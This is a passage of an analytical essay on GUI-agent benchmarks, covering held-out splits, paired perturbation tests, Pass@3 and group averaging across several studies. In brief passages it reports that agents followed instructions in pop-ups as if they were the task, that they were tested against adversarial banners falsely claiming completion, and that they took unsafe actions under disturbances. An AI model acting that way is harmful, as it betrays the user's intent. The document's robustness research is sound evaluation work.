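In GUI Odyssey, the app split may contain more short recordings than the device split, or more of the easier kinds of task. On the random split, OdysseyAgent completed 26.84% of tasks involving system tools and settings but only 0.84% of shopping tasks. As with the device and app splits, the ranking of social sharing and media tasks depends on the measure used. The agent had higher step accuracy on social sharing than on media tasks (77.61% against 76.49%) but lower whole-task success (7.49% against 11.54%).

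Errors may also cluster differently. A foldable screen changes the layout throughout a task, which could cause an occasional mistake in almost every recording. A confusing app could cause many mistakes in some recordings and none in others, so more tasks would be free of errors at the same step accuracy. The two averages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Evaluators could do so by publishing whole-task success by task length and type, then comparing the splits within the same length and type.

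Step accuracy gives more information than whole-task success about an agent that rarely finishes a task, such as OdysseyAgent on unseen tasks. If that split contains roughly a tenth of the recordings, the agent's 0.30% success rate represents only two or three completed tasks. Whole-task success is closer to what users care about, though scoring against recordings tends to understate it.

### One foldable phone and the rarest apps

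Lu and colleagues held out the foldable phone because it differs a lot from the other devices, which makes the test demanding. But it is the only device in the test set, so its 1,262 recordings give a fairly precise score for that phone without showing how much scores vary between unseen phones. Scores might barely drop on an ordinary new phone.

Leaving each of the six devices out of training in turn would give a better estimate and show whether the foldable is typical. This would take six training runs of about 24 hours each on an A100 graphics processor. All six are emulated Google devices, so the test would still not cover phones from other manufacturers.

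The app split has a different problem, which is that the held-out apps are rare in the dataset as well as new to the agent. Lu and colleagues sorted the 201 apps into 25 classes, such as video and music, and held out the apps with the fewest recordings in each class. Rare apps may differ from common ones in ways that matter even to an agent trained on neither. They may have less conventional layouts, or the base model may have seen fewer pictures of them.

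AndroidControl gives some evidence that the kind of app affects accuracy even without tuning. GPT-4, which was not tuned on the dataset, got 45.6% of steps right in Google's own apps and 28.7% in apps from other developers. Li and colleagues suggest that popular apps have friendlier interfaces and better accessibility trees, which their agents read instead of screenshots. OdysseyAgent reads screenshots, so only the first reason applies to it directly, but a drop in accuracy on rare apps can still reflect more than a lack of training on them.

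The app split also mixes new and familiar screens. A recording belongs to the test set if it uses any held-out app, but the other apps in the task can be common ones from training. An agent copying an address from an obscure travel app into a well-known notes app sees unfamiliar screens for only part of the task. Calculating step accuracy only on screens from held-out apps would better measure performance on new apps. To separate the effect of an app being new from the effect of it being rare, evaluators could draw the held-out apps at random within each class, or hold out some common apps as well and report results for common and rare apps separately.

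### More training data in AndroidControl

AndroidControl was designed to measure how much extra training data helps. Each demonstration has a high-level instruction for the whole task, such as setting an alarm for Saturday mornings, and a low-level instruction for each step, such as setting the hours to 6. Li and colleagues tuned PaLM 2S, a Google language model, on 5 to 13,604 demonstrations. The table gives the tuned model's step accuracy with high-level instructions.

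| Training demonstrations | Familiar test set | Unseen apps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.7% | 11.9 points |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 12.3 points |

The gap grows even though the agent improves on both test sets. In training, it learns some things that work in any app and others that work only in the apps it has practised on. A developer who looked only at the gap would prefer the model with five demonstrations, which does worse on both sets. With low-level instructions, the final gap is only 4.7 points, probably because pressing a button on request is much the same in every app, while the right sequence of screens has to be found separately for each one.

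Li and colleagues found that step accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, and they extrapolated from this trend. To complete 95% of five-step tasks, an agent must get about 99% of steps right, since 0.99 to the fifth power is about 0.95. They estimate that reaching that accuracy would take 2 million demonstrations for familiar apps and tasks but 150 million for unseen ones. Their estimates for 95% step accuracy are as follows.

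| Instructions | Familiar | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level | 500,000 demonstrations | 10 million |
| High-level | 1 million | 60 million |

The figures for unseen apps and tasks are rough extrapolations. The largest is about 11,000 times the size of the experiment's biggest training set, and a straight-line fit would eventually predict accuracy above 100%. The estimates also come from a single model that reads text descriptions of the screen. The difference in slope is better supported, because it appears within the measured range. Between 1,000 and 13,604 demonstrations, accuracy rose by 13.2 points on the familiar test set and by 7.4 points on unseen apps.

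AndroidControl's three unseen splits share many of their recordings. The unseen-app split has 631 recordings, the unseen-task split has 803 and the unseen-category split has 700, for a total of 2,134. But the whole test set has only 1,543 recordings, and 721 of those are in the familiar split, which leaves 822 for the other three. At least 612 of the 631 recordings in the unseen-app split must therefore also be in the unseen-task split. The close scores for apps, tasks and categories come largely from the same recordings, so they don't show that new apps and new tasks are equally hard for an agent.

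The unseen splits also have simpler screens, with 182 to 185 elements on average, compared with 222 in the training set and the familiar test set. Li and colleagues trace this to a few apps with extremely crowded screens, none of which happened to fall into the unseen splits. When they removed the most crowded 5% of apps from the whole dataset, the average dropped to 181. Having fewer elements to choose from may make an agent's task easier, in which case the measured gap is too small.

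### Checking whether the held-out tasks are harder

An agent may score lower on a held-out split because it lacks practice with that kind of task or because the tasks are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. If the model is trained on European fields and tested on North American ones, its accuracy may fall because the fields look different. It may also fall because the wheat in the test images grows more densely, which would make the heads harder for any model to find, including one trained in North America.

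The cheaper of two checks is to score an untuned model on every split. It has had no practice on the familiar apps in the training set, so a drop in its score suggests that the held-out tasks are harder. Let F be the familiar test set and H the held-out one. The loss from lack of practice is then roughly

$$\text{loss} \approx \left(s_F^{\text{tuned}} - s_H^{\text{tuned}}\right) - \left(s_F^{\text{untuned}} - s_H^{\text{untuned}}\right)$$

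The formula assumes that harder tasks would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. It works best when the untuned model is the version of the tuned model from before its training and scores well above zero.

| Comparison | Gap for the tuned model | Untuned model | Its gap | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI Odyssey, unseen tasks | 18.5 points | GPT-4V | 6.8 points | 11.7 points |
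| GUI Odyssey, unseen tasks | 18.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | −1.3 | 19.8 |
| AndroidControl, unseen apps, high-level | 12.3 | PaLM 2S with 5 demonstrations | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| AndroidControl, unseen apps, low-level | 4.7 | PaLM 2S with 5 demonstrations | −1.2 | 5.9 |
| Trace2World, unseen apps | 9.6 | Qwen3.5-9B before training | 1.0 | 8.6 |

For GUI Odyssey, the check is inconclusive. Lu and colleagues tested the untuned models on 500 samples from each split. GPT-4V got 18.76% of steps right on the random split and 12.00% on unseen tasks, which suggests that the unseen tasks are inherently harder. Subtracting this 6.76-point drop from OdysseyAgent's still leaves a loss of almost 12 points. But GPT-4V lost 36% of its score and OdysseyAgent only 25%, so harder tasks could explain OdysseyAgent's entire drop if they reduce every model's score by the same proportion.

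Gemini Pro Vision scored 3.27% on the random split and slightly more on all three held-out splits (4.60% on tasks, 5.20% on the device and 5.40% on apps). It failed on nearly every step, so its scores are weak evidence about which steps are harder. Untuned Qwen-VL would be a more suitable control, since OdysseyAgent started from it, but it would help only if its scores were well above zero.

AndroidControl gives clearer evidence. After five demonstrations, PaLM 2S is barely tuned and scores similarly on familiar and unseen apps. Most of the gap that appears with more demonstrations therefore seems to come from training on the familiar apps. With low-level instructions and 100 demonstrations, the model scored 3.1 to 4.1 points higher on the unseen splits, which is consistent with their simpler screens.

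In Trace2World, the familiar test set consists of new tasks in the 40 training apps. Before training, the base model completed 40.2% of those tasks and 39.2% of the tasks in unseen apps, so the two sets looked about equally hard. But six other models, also untrained in these simulated apps, all scored 1.8 to 6.2 points lower on the unseen apps. If the largest of those gaps reflects the true difference in difficulty, the loss from lack of practice is 3.4 points instead of 8.6. Agents also had 30 steps for every task in the unseen apps, but 45 steps for 192 of the 512 familiar tasks.

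Android in the Wild shows the risk of relying on a single untuned model for comparison. The tuned agent's accuracy fell by 9.9 points on Android 13. PaLM 2 without examples scored about the same on both test sets, 30.9% and 31.6%, so the whole drop seems to come from the new version. But PaLM 2 with five worked examples and a history of its actions fell from 39.6% to 29.5%, about as much as the tuned agent. That result doesn't support the same conclusion. Rawles and colleagues tested each PaLM 2 setup on only 288 recordings per split, and the model could tap only elements that the software had detected. A third of the recordings in the random test set included taps elsewhere, so PaLM 2's score also depended on how many such taps a split contained.

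The stronger check keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data. In the invented example of an agent tuned with and without phone data, the loss was the difference between two scores on the same phone tasks. Koh and colleagues call the ideal version test-to-test. One model trains only on the test group, another trains only on the other groups, and both are scored on the same test set. The training sets should be the same size, which is rarely possible because the held-out group is usually small. No WILDS dataset uses this comparison.

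Their practical alternative, mixed-to-test, replaces part of the original training set with examples from the test group, keeps the total size about the same, and sets aside other examples from the group for the test. On the wheat images, a model trained on the mixed set scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for a model trained without images from the test regions. Both models were tested on the same images, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the 13.7-point difference. The method may slightly understate the loss in performance, because the mixed model has to learn both groups at once.

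GUI Odyssey already has the recordings for a comparison of this kind. Its random split puts about three quarters of the foldable phone's 1,262 recordings in training and leaves around 315 for testing. Evaluators could use those 315 to score both the random-split model and the device-split model, which was trained without the foldable's recordings. The training sets are similar in size, with about 5,800 recordings in the random split and 6,473 in the device split. The difference between the two scores would estimate the loss on an unseen device much better than the published drop from 74.25% to 68.23%, which reflects different test recordings as well as different training data.

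Koh and colleagues accept a comparison between different test sets if there are many groups and the training groups are chosen at random. The groups are then roughly interchangeable, so neither test set should be much harder than the other. The websites in Android in the Wild come closest to meeting this condition. One foldable phone, the rarest apps in each class, and ten apps chosen one per domain do not meet it. For Trace2World, a mixed-to-test comparison would require training a second agent, with tasks from the ten held-out apps replacing some of the 2,048 training tasks, and testing both agents on the same 176 tasks.

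## Running the same task on a changed interface

A mixed-to-test comparison needs a second round of training, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial model. But they can change the software that the finished agent operates. In a paired design, evaluators run each task twice with the same instruction and success check. They change one feature of the environment between runs, such as the colour theme, and compare the outcomes task by task. This measures a loss under shift without requiring knowledge of the training data.

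*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) examined whether agents do worse on phone screens full of one person's own content, such as past orders and group chats. In recordings from 83 people's phones, six open models did 4.88 points worse on screens with such content. But the people in the recordings were also doing different tasks, so the personal screens may have come with harder requests. Pairing solves this problem by testing the same task on both kinds of screen.

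Park and colleagues built a pipeline called PAIR, which fills the same apps with content suited to different user profiles. They then gave each agent the same request in each user's version of an app. The six agents completed 47.5% to 53.7% of tasks on average, but succeeded for every user on only 16.7% to 25.8% of task types. Some of that difference is due to chance, because an agent that succeeds half the time will fail for somebody even if all the screens are identical.

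A paired benchmark can still include unpaired comparisons. Park and colleagues found that agents did 7 to 15 points worse on steps involving personal content than on steps involving shared controls, such as navigation menus. But the steps themselves differ, and picking one post from a long list may be harder than opening a menu, regardless of whose list it is.

### What pairing controls and what it gives up

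Two sets of tasks can differ in length, wording, apps and the number of ways to go wrong. Running the same set on both interfaces keeps these constant, so they can't explain a difference between the runs. Comparing the results task by task also removes much of the noise. If a task is far too hard, for example, the agent fails it on both interfaces, so it adds nothing to the difference.

After the change, the task must still be possible and the success check must still work. The step limit can also affect the result. If an agent needs nine steps on the original interface and the limit is ten, two extra steps to close pop-ups will make it fail, even if it handles them perfectly.

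These tests are less realistic because evaluators need software they can alter and reset, which usually means simplified apps or saved copies of websites. Evaluators also choose how strong each change is, and a larger font or more frequent pop-ups would probably cause a larger drop in performance. A real update may change the layout, wording and functions together, and its effect may not equal the sum of the effects of each change tested separately.

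Paired tests are even harder to design for whole platforms, because so much changes at once. A paired test can show that an agent fails when an on-screen keyboard covers half the screen. To work out how much of the gap between desktop and phone results comes from keyboards, evaluators also need to know how often the keyboard covers that much of the screen in the phone tasks.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

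Suppose evaluators run 100 tasks before and after a change to the interface, with these invented results.

| | Completed after | Failed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed before | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Failed before | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The agent lost 18 tasks and gained 6. With L tasks lost, G gained and n in total, the net drop in the success rate is

$$s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}} = \frac{L - G}{n} = \frac{18 - 6}{100} = 12 \text{ points}$$

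This is the absolute loss. The relative loss divides it by the original success rate:

$$\frac{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.48}{0.60} = 20\%$$

Of the 60 working tasks, 18 stopped working, or 30%, a share that neither number measures. Evaluators should publish the lost and gained counts as well as the two success rates. Losing 12 tasks and gaining none would produce the same net drop but would be much stronger evidence that the change does harm. The standard significance test for paired outcomes uses only the lost and gained counts.

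Some tasks will change outcome even if nothing changes on the screen, because agents do not act the same way every time. Running the original tasks twice shows how many. If 7 tasks go from success to failure on the second run and 7 go from failure to success, the 6 gains in the table look like ordinary variation, but the 18 losses are well above it.

Testing the change only on the 60 tasks that the agent completed the first time would save money but exaggerate the loss. The agent can't gain any tasks in such a test, and even the repeat on the unchanged interface would seem to show a drop from 60 to 53.

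### OpenApps: fifteen tasks in eight versions

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces six small browser apps for paired testing: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Text files set the appearance and content of each app, so a researcher can switch to a dark theme or fill the calendar with events by editing a few lines. A task counts as complete only if the final state of the apps matches the target exactly.

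The main experiment had 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. Seven agents attempted them in eight versions of the apps. One version was the default, three changed the appearance (a dark theme, black and white, and a script font), and four changed the content (German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, and adversarial text such as a banner stating that the task is complete). The main experiment and some smaller ones took more than 10,000 runs in total.

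Ullrich and colleagues measure reliability by how much an agent's results vary from run to run, using the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation (MAD). They calculate each one within a single version and then over the runs from all versions together. With n runs of a task in each of d versions, the mean absolute deviations are

$$\text{MAD}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i - \bar r|, \qquad \text{MAD}_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{nd} |r_i - \bar r|$$

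where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\bar r$ is the mean of the runs in that sum. Take an agent that always succeeds in a light theme and never in a dark one. Its deviation within each version is 0, but its overall deviation is 0.5 on either measure. An agent that succeeds half the time in both themes has a deviation of 0.5 within each version and 0.5 overall, so the theme makes no difference to it. For three of the tested models (Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS), the overall standard deviation was often more than twice the one within a fixed version.

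Both measures need to be read alongside the success rate. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and its mean absolute deviation is $2p(1-p)$. Both are zero whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. The model LLaVA has very low deviations because it completed at most 4% of the tasks in any version.

In the best-known result, the success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, varied between 63% and 4% depending on the version. These figures exclude tasks that the model didn't complete in any version. Over all 15 tasks, its success rate was 29% in the best version and 2% in the worst. Including every task shrinks the absolute difference from 59 percentage points to 27, but the relative loss barely changes, from 94% to 93%. This is because excluding the tasks that always fail multiplies both success rates by the same factor. That factor is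 a little over two, so the 63% and 4% figures must be based on only about seven of the 15 tasks.

The filter also makes agents hard to compare, because it leaves out different tasks for each one. The rates over all 15 tasks don't have this problem.

| Agent | Default version | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (script font) | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) | 13 points |
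| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (script font) | 38 points |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% (German, adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading descriptions) | 21 points |

The range is the gap between the best and worst of eight versions, which would differ somewhat by chance even if the version had no effect. Kimi-VL lost at most 19 points compared with the default. Some changes also helped. GPT-4o did worst in the default version, and Qwen2.5-VL did best with misleading descriptions, for no obvious reason.

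The two strongest models were much steadier than UI-TARS, but they had the advantage of receiving the accessibility tree as well as screenshots, while UI-TARS works from screenshots alone. A new font or colour leaves the text in the tree unchanged. In a smaller test on 12 tasks, GPT-4o's success rate in the default version was 100% with the tree and 11% without it. GPT-4o's small range may therefore reflect its access to the tree more than its ability to read unfamiliar screens.

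The effect of a change can also depend on settings that the evaluators hold fixed. With screenshots of 1920 × 1080 pixels, UI-TARS completed 69% of tasks in the default theme and 6% in the dark theme. At 1280 × 720 pixels, the rates were 63% and 61%. Evaluators who tested only at the lower resolution would have missed the problem with the dark theme.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks take only a few steps. The results show that superficial changes can have large effects on weak agents, but they don't show how large the effects would be on current ones.

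### RealGUINoise: cookie banners, phone calls and other disturbances

OpenApps mostly changes how an app looks and what it contains. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds disturbances, using saved copies of websites such as Amazon, the BBC and YouTube, and modified versions of five open-source Android apps. The 42 types fall into four categories: visual, such as a cookie banner or tiny text; temporal, such as an incoming call; behavioural, where controls respond in unexpected ways; and logical, where the content is misleading or contradictory.

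The benchmark has 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on mobile. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times with the disturbance and three times without it, in at most ten steps per run. In a pilot study, people completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within the same limit, which suggests that the tasks were still possible. A task counts as solved if at least one of the three runs succeeds, a measure called Pass@3. GPT-5.5 judges success from the recorded run, and it agreed with human judges 94% of the time in the pilot.

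All seven agents did worse with disturbances. Relative losses ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web agent, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a mobile agent. The table shows four of the seven.

| Agent | Platform | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | 85.6% | 71.4% | 14.2 points | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager | Web | 31.3% | 17.9% | 13.4 points | 42.9% |
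| Mobile-Agent-E | Mobile | 40.0% | 25.7% | 14.3 points | 35.8% |
| AppAgent | Mobile | 40.0% | 8.6% | 31.4 points | 78.6% |

The first three agents have almost the same absolute loss but very different relative losses. With disturbances, each completes about 14 fewer tasks per hundred. For WebVoyager, that is nearly half the tasks it could complete without them. A low relative loss alone is not a reason to choose an agent, since an agent that solves few tasks may still solve most of them under disturbances and be the worse choice.

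These results don't establish that disturbances do more harm on phones than on the web, because no agent ran on both platforms. The five web agents and the two mobile agents differ in how they read the screen and how they choose where to click. The tasks and disturbances also differ, with 39 types of disturbance on the web and seven on mobile.

The two mobile agents show how much the choice of agent matters. Both use GPT-5.5, and each solved 14 of the 35 undisturbed tasks. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E solved nine and AppAgent three. If Wu and colleagues had tested only Mobile-Agent-E on mobile, they would have found a smaller relative loss there than WebVoyager's on the web. A fair comparison of platforms would need the same agent on both, with the same disturbances on matched tasks.

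The results by type of disturbance need similar care. Temporal disturbances caused a relative loss of 35.3%, compared with 16.0% for visual ones, but with 207 tasks and 42 types, there are only about five tasks per type. The effect of a call is measured by comparing the same tasks with and without it. Different types come with different tasks, so a difference between calls and cookie banners could partly reflect the tasks.

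Disturbances also made both mobile agents less safe. Neither agent took any action that the annotators had marked as unsafe when there were no disturbances. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E avoided such actions in 80.0% of runs and AppAgent in 54.3%. The success rate alone doesn't measure this, because an agent can take an unsafe action and still complete the task.

### Why one success in three runs hides unreliability

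If an agent has probability p of completing a task in one run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in three is

$$\text{Pass@3} = 1 - (1-p)^3$$

An agent that works half the time scores 87.5% if a task counts as passed when at least one of three independent attempts succeeds. Someone who asks it once to book a table still faces a 50% chance of failure, and may not notice in time to ask again.

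Pass@3 can also understate a loss. If a disturbance lowers the chance of success on a task from 90% to 50%, pass@3 drops from 99.9% to 87.5%, a loss of about 12 points instead of 40. At low success rates, pass@3 exaggerates the absolute loss, turning a drop from 30% to 10% into one from 66% to 27%. It always understates the relative loss on a single task, but the relative loss in an average over easy and hard tasks can be too small or too large.

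A stricter measure counts a task only if every run succeeds. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their agent RoTS-32B had a 47.4% success rate on OSWorld, the suite of Linux desktop tasks, but completed only 33.8% of the tasks in all four attempts. If every task had a 47.4% chance of success in each attempt, the agent would have completed only about 5% of them all four times. Most of its successes must therefore have come from tasks that it completes consistently. Pass@3 can't distinguish these from tasks that the agent completes occasionally.

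For paired tests, the simplest solution is to average the single-run success rate over all runs. Wu and colleagues already have three runs per condition, so they would not need any more.

### AndroidReality: changing what the agent sees, does and meets next

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) reuses AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, along with their instructions and success checks. It adds a program between the agent and the Android emulator that can apply 24 perturbations, or controlled changes, of three kinds.

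- State perturbations change what the agent sees, for example through a larger font, a dark theme or a rotated screen.
- Action perturbations interfere with what the agent does. A tap may arrive late or have no effect.
- Transition perturbations put an unexpected screen in the way, such as an advertisement, a permission request or a notification.

The step limit is 20 times the number of steps a person needs, which leaves plenty of room for closing pop-ups.

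Liu and colleagues tested eight open models and report that perturbations lowered success by 13 to 36 points. They ran six of the models both with and without perturbations. For the two UI-TARS models, they took the undisturbed scores from the developers' own paper and used the same score as the baseline for all three kinds of perturbation. The 36-point loss comes from this second comparison, so it includes the effect of any difference in set-up between the two papers.

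| Model | Undisturbed | Perturbed | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 points | 24% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 points | 35% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 points | 46% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 points | 31% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 points | 35% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 points | 36% |

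GUI-Owl-1.5-4B had the smallest absolute loss, but it also had the lowest undisturbed score, and Liu and colleagues point out that a model that completes few tasks can lose only a few. GUI-Owl-7B had the smallest relative loss. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B had the largest absolute loss, while GUI-Owl-1.5-2B had the largest relative loss. Larger models were not consistently more robust on either measure.

State perturbations caused the most uniform losses. When the layout changed, agents often tapped where a button would have been on the normal screen, and some repeated the same tap dozens of times. Action perturbations did the least damage, because agents tend to retry when nothing happens. When a pop-up appeared, some agents followed its instructions as if they were part of the task, and others closed it correctly but then lost track of what they had been doing.

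Each task has only one perturbation, so the types of perturbation are again tested on different tasks. Message notifications appear to do the most harm, reducing average success over the six GUI-Owl models from 73% to 13%, but that group seems to contain only five tasks, since every undisturbed score in it is a multiple of 20%. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B did better with the dark theme than without it. Liu and colleagues ran each combination of task and perturbation once, so a few chance failures could change the ranking of types. Running every task with every perturbation, as OpenApps does with its eight versions, would allow a fair ranking but require 24 times as many perturbed runs.

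### TransBench: the same pages on different versions and platforms

*TransBench* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses real apps and the real differences between them. It has 1,459 screenshots of 81 Chinese apps, with pages matched across an older Android version, a newer one, iOS and the web. For example, the home page of the shopping app Jingdong appears in all four forms. The agent sees one screenshot with an instruction and has to click the right element, which is called grounding. This tests a single click rather than a whole task.

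The pairing is looser than in the other benchmarks because Lu and colleagues generated instructions separately for each screenshot, so matching pages have different instructions. This was partly necessary because many buttons had no counterpart. In 20 pairs of old and new Android pages, only 29.6% of the elements were unchanged, and 30.8% were new. The web set also covers only 47 of the apps.

| Model | Old Android | New Android | iOS | Web |
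|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.9% | 90.3% | 84.7% | 79.8% |
| UGround | 86.9% | 87.7% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| OS-Atlas | 84.5% | 84.6% | 79.6% | 74.8% |
| Aria-UI | 81.0% | 81.4% | 77.6% | 66.9% |
| CogAgent | 76.0% | 75.7% | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| SeeClick | 46.9% | 46.4% | 43.6% | 15.4% |

Each model's scores on the two Android versions differ by at most 1.4 points, while its score on the web is 9 to 31 points lower than on new Android. An update can redesign most of a page without making it harder on average. Besides unfamiliar layouts, the web gap could come from the web set having more elements per screenshot (about 70, compared with 45 on new Android) or fewer apps.

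Lu and colleagues then tuned Aria-UI on data from one source at a time. They used 5,000 examples each from old Android, iOS and a mixture of everything, and 4,000 from the web.

| Tuning data | Old Android | New Android | iOS | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 81.4% | 77.6% | 66.9% |
| Old Android | 89.4% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| iOS | 86.8% | 87.1% | 82.0% | 73.7% |
| Web | 84.1% | 84.9% | 80.6% | 66.5% |
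| Mixture | 87.2% | 88.2% | 83.2% | 76.5% |

Tuning on old Android raised accuracy on new Android by 7.0 points. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge of an old version carries over to the new one. But tuning on iOS raised the same score by 5.7 points and tuning on the web raised it by 3.5, so most of the gain didn't require seeing the old version. The model may have learned general things, such as the wording of the benchmark's instructions or what Chinese apps look like. Accuracy on a sample of elements added in the update also rose by about 7 points, from 80.2% to 87.5%, which fits general learning better than memorising buttons.

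Tuning on web pages improved scores on every platform except the web, which may be an artefact of the test. Tuning used 4,000 of the web set's 4,191 instructions. The untuned score of 66.9% covers the full set, while the tuned score must either include the training examples or come from at most 191 others, so comparing the two isn't fair. The same problem affects the old Android and iOS models on their own platforms. Scores on platforms a model wasn't tuned on are more trustworthy, and they improved in every case.

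Lu and colleagues tuned Aria-UI on 18 apps from seven categories. Its accuracy rose on 35 other apps from those categories and rose slightly less on 28 apps from different ones. They conclude that platform and version matter more than the kind of app. The evidence supports this for platforms, but in untuned models the version made less difference than anything else they measured.

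## Turning group results into a summary

OS-Omni v1 gives seven success rates for each of nine models, one for each platform and one for the 12 cross-device workflows. Ranking the models requires combining these rates, and the method can change which model comes first. The table shows results for the three strongest models, with counts calculated from the percentages Shen and colleagues published.

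| Group | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 48 | 32 (66.7%) | 30 (62.5%) | 28 (58.3%) |
| Linux | 48 | 43 (89.6%) | 41 (85.4%) | 46 (95.8%) |
| macOS | 48 | 24 (50.0%) | 26 (54.2%) | 19 (39.6%) |
| iOS | 48 | 16 (33.3%) | 20 (41.7%) | 9 (18.8%) |
| Android | 48 | 37 (77.1%) | 39 (81.3%) | 32 (66.7%) |
| Web | 48 | 42 (87.5%) | 34 (70.8%) | 39 (81.3%) |
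| Cross-device | 12 | 7 (58.3%) | 10 (83.3%) | 6 (50.0%) |
| Total | 300 | 201 | 200 | 179 |

The other six models solved from 0 tasks (Qwen 3.8 9B) to 90 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The published v1 results leave out some current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Five summaries and the decisions they serve

Let $n_g$ be the number of tasks in group g and $k_g$ the number the agent completes, so that its success rate in the group is $s_g = k_g / n_g$. The **pooled average**, also called the micro average, counts every task equally:

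$$S_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_g k_g}{\sum_g n_g}$$

The pooled average for GPT-6 Astra is 201/300, or 67.0%. A developer can use it to check whether a new version of an agent completes more of the same suite than the old one. It predicts performance in use only if people give the agent roughly the same mix of tasks as in the suite.

The **balanced average**, or macro average, counts every group equally. With G groups, it is

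$$S_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g s_g$$

A balanced average suits a developer who wants an agent to work equally well everywhere, especially if the group sizes only reflect where the tasks came from. In MMBench-GUI, for example, Linux has 38% of the live tasks and macOS has 7%, but a balanced average would give each of the five platforms with live tasks a weight of 20%.

The **usage-weighted average** replaces the equal weights with each group's expected share of use, $u_g$, where the shares add up to one:

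$$S_{\text{usage}} = \sum_g u_g \, s_g$$

This is the natural choice for a buyer who knows which devices the agent will run on. A company with 900 Windows laptops and 100 Macs has little reason to give both systems the same weight.

The **worst-group score** is the lowest of the group rates, and the **spread** is the distance between the highest and the lowest:

$$S_{\text{worst}} = \min_g s_g, \qquad \text{spread} = \max_g s_g - \min_g s_g$$

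The worst-group score matters to anyone who has to promise a minimum level of service, such as a public agency whose users bring their own devices. A developer can also use it to decide which platform to work on next. The spread indicates how misleading a single average could be for someone who uses only one platform. The spread is a poor basis for choosing between agents, because an agent that fails everywhere has a spread of zero.

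| Model | Pooled | Balanced | Worst group | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.0% | 66.1% | 33.3% (iOS) | 56.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 68.5% | 41.7% (iOS) | 43.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.7% | 58.6% | 18.8% (iOS) | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.0% | 30.4% | 12.5% (iOS) | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 24.3% | 23.5% | 6.3% (Windows) | 62.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.7% | 22.0% | 4.2% (macOS) | 45.8 |
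| Qwen 3.8 Max | 11.7% | 13.1% | 4.2% (macOS) | 27.1 |

Gemini 4 Argon has the largest spread. Its pooled average of 59.7% is close to its 58.3% success rate on Windows, but it solved 46 of the 48 Linux tasks and only nine of the 48 iOS tasks. Someone who relied on the pooled figure would expect the agent to finish about three in five iOS tasks, but it would finish fewer than one in five.

GLM-5.3 is a less obvious case because its average is low anyway. It solved 73 tasks, 33 of them on Linux and 22 on the web. The web tasks also run on Ubuntu, so three quarters of its successes came from a single operating system.

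### How twelve tasks change the winner

GPT-6 Astra solved one more task in total than Claude Opus 5.5, but Claude leads by 2.4 points on the balanced average. Shen and colleagues call Claude the strongest model based on that average, and they attribute the difference in ranking to the cross-device results. On the six platforms alone, GPT-6 Astra solved 194 of 288 tasks (67.4%) and Claude solved 190 (66.0%).

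Each of those two percentages is both a pooled and a balanced average. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper about metrics for language models, gives two conditions under which a ratio of sums equals the average of the separate ratios. For test suites, this means the pooled and balanced averages are equal if every group has the same number of tasks, or if the agent has the same success rate in every group. OS-Omni's six platforms meet the first condition, with 48 tasks each. The cross-device group has only 12, so adding it makes the two averages differ.

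In the pooled average, every task is worth 1/300 of the total. In the balanced average, each of the seven groups is worth a seventh, so a task on one of the platforms is worth 1/336 and a cross-device task is worth 1/84, four times as much. Claude solved three more cross-device tasks than GPT-6 Astra and four fewer of the others. Its lead is therefore

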